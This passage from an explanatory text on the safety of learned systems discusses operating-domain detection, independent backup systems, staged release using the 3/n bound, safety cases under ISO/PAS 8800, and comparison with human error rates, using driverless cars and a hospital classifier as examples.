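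Someone or something also has to detect when the system leaves its domain. If a network decides this from camera images, fog or glare may affect that decision along with the rest of the system. If drivers decide, they will sometimes use the system where they should not. ISO treats this as misuse that developers should foresee.

### Independent backup systems

A backup can catch failures nobody predicted, as long as it does not fail at the same time as the main system. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this condition matters for a system that follows the majority of three programs, each of which runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. If they are not, it could fail as often as about once in 100 hours.

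It is hard to confirm that separately written versions of a program fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions separately, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, even this kind of test would take too long. In Butler and Finelli's example, versions each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about 300.

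Networks trained on the same data make poor backups for each other. A second copy of the hospital classifier would also follow the marker and repeat every error. A backup that used only the body sign would share just 15% of the errors at either hospital, and doctors could settle cases where the two disagreed. But to build this backup, the developer would have to know which feature to give it.

For some tasks, engineers can make the backup so simple that it may contain no faults at all. Suppose the main system fails once in 1,000 dangerous situations, and experts who have examined the backup see a 1% chance that it contains any fault. Whether the backup is faulty does not depend on which situations defeat the main system, so the chance that both fail is at most

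1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This reasoning doesn't require measuring joint failures. Its weak points are that the 1% is a judgement and that the backup may rely on the same network for its inputs. Even a flawless rule for stopping the car before an obstacle can fail if that network has to detect the obstacle. A radar sensor with its own simple logic would help, but it might make the car brake for harmless metal signs, and an unnecessary stop on a freeway is also dangerous.

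Many current systems rely on a person as the backup. People and networks use different features, but people pay less attention the longer the system works well. ISO lists a driver falling asleep while supervising a highway assistant as a foreseeable misuse.

### Releasing in stages

Kalra and Paddock concluded that it may be impossible to establish the safety of driverless cars before the public uses them. They recommended pilot studies, and regulation that changes as evidence comes in. A company could begin with a few cars and expand only while their safety record stays clean.

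The 3/n bound shows how much risk each stage adds. After n miles without a death, the death rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If the next stage covers another n miles, the expected number of deaths in it is therefore below

3/n × n = 3

This holds at every stage if each stage doubles the total distance driven. A staged release therefore limits the harm an unknown failure can do before anyone notices it, unlike a sudden release to millions of cars. A staged release does not eliminate that harm, and the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

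The calculation also assumes that the next n miles resemble the first n. Companies tend to start in easy places and expand into harder ones, where new conditions can make a shortcut fail. Each new city or season therefore needs its own small initial deployment. Monitoring must also detect failures promptly, but the available methods do so reliably only when true labels arrive. Crashes are hard to overlook, but a missed diagnosis may not be discovered for years.

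### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for such an argument, which it terms an assurance argument. For the hospital classifier, the main claim might be that it is safe to use at the second hospital. Supporting claims could be that it is at least 80% accurate there, that it does not depend on anything outside the body, and that staff would notice a decline in its performance. Tests on several hundred labelled local scans would support the first supporting claim, and swapping the markers between scans would test the second.

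This classifier would fail both tests, although it scored 95% at the first hospital. A safety case can reveal a weakness that an accuracy figure does not, because the developer has to explain why the result should hold elsewhere. It can also combine pieces of evidence that are too weak on their own, such as a restricted domain, a backup and a few million miles without an incident.

The argument's weakness is that the developer usually writes it and wants it to succeed. If nobody thinks of a claim, the document won't show that it is missing. For example, a classifier that relied on the sharpness of the whole scan would still pass the marker test, and the document would look complete. Independent expert review reduces this problem, particularly if the reviewers can run their own tests, but they too can only test for what they think of. The argument also has to change with the system. ISO provides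 for re-evaluating it periodically during use, since a new scanner or a retrained model can invalidate evidence that was sound when the regulator read it.

### Human operators also fail unpredictably

Defenders of learned systems can reply that nobody can list the failures of a human driver or doctor either. Authorities license drivers after a short test and accept that some will cause crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that human error causes more than 90% of US crashes, and that alcohol, which cannot impair an automated car, plays a part in 41% of the fatal ones. If regulators waited for near certainty, people would continue to die in crashes that a better system could have prevented.

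The reply is a good reason to compare systems with people rather than with perfection, but it is less convincing as a defence of approving a network on a similarly short test. Examiners can rely on long experience of how people who pass the test behave elsewhere. Someone who stops for a pedestrian during the test will also recognise one in front of an unfamiliar wall, whereas a network that stops for the same pedestrian may have learned a pattern that is absent on the next street.

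Human errors are also spread over many people, so a sign that one driver in a thousand misreads causes only an occasional crash. Every car that runs the same network will misread the sign on the same day if the network gets it wrong. Using one network in every car also has an advantage, because a single repair can reach the whole fleet overnight, while no course of lessons reaches every driver.

Comparing a system with people also requires reliable figures for both. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the human death rate is known far more precisely than that of any automated fleet. The human rate also changes over time, falling from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because of better vehicle design. A system that only matched the 1994 rate would have been nearly 60% more deadly than human drivers by 2013.
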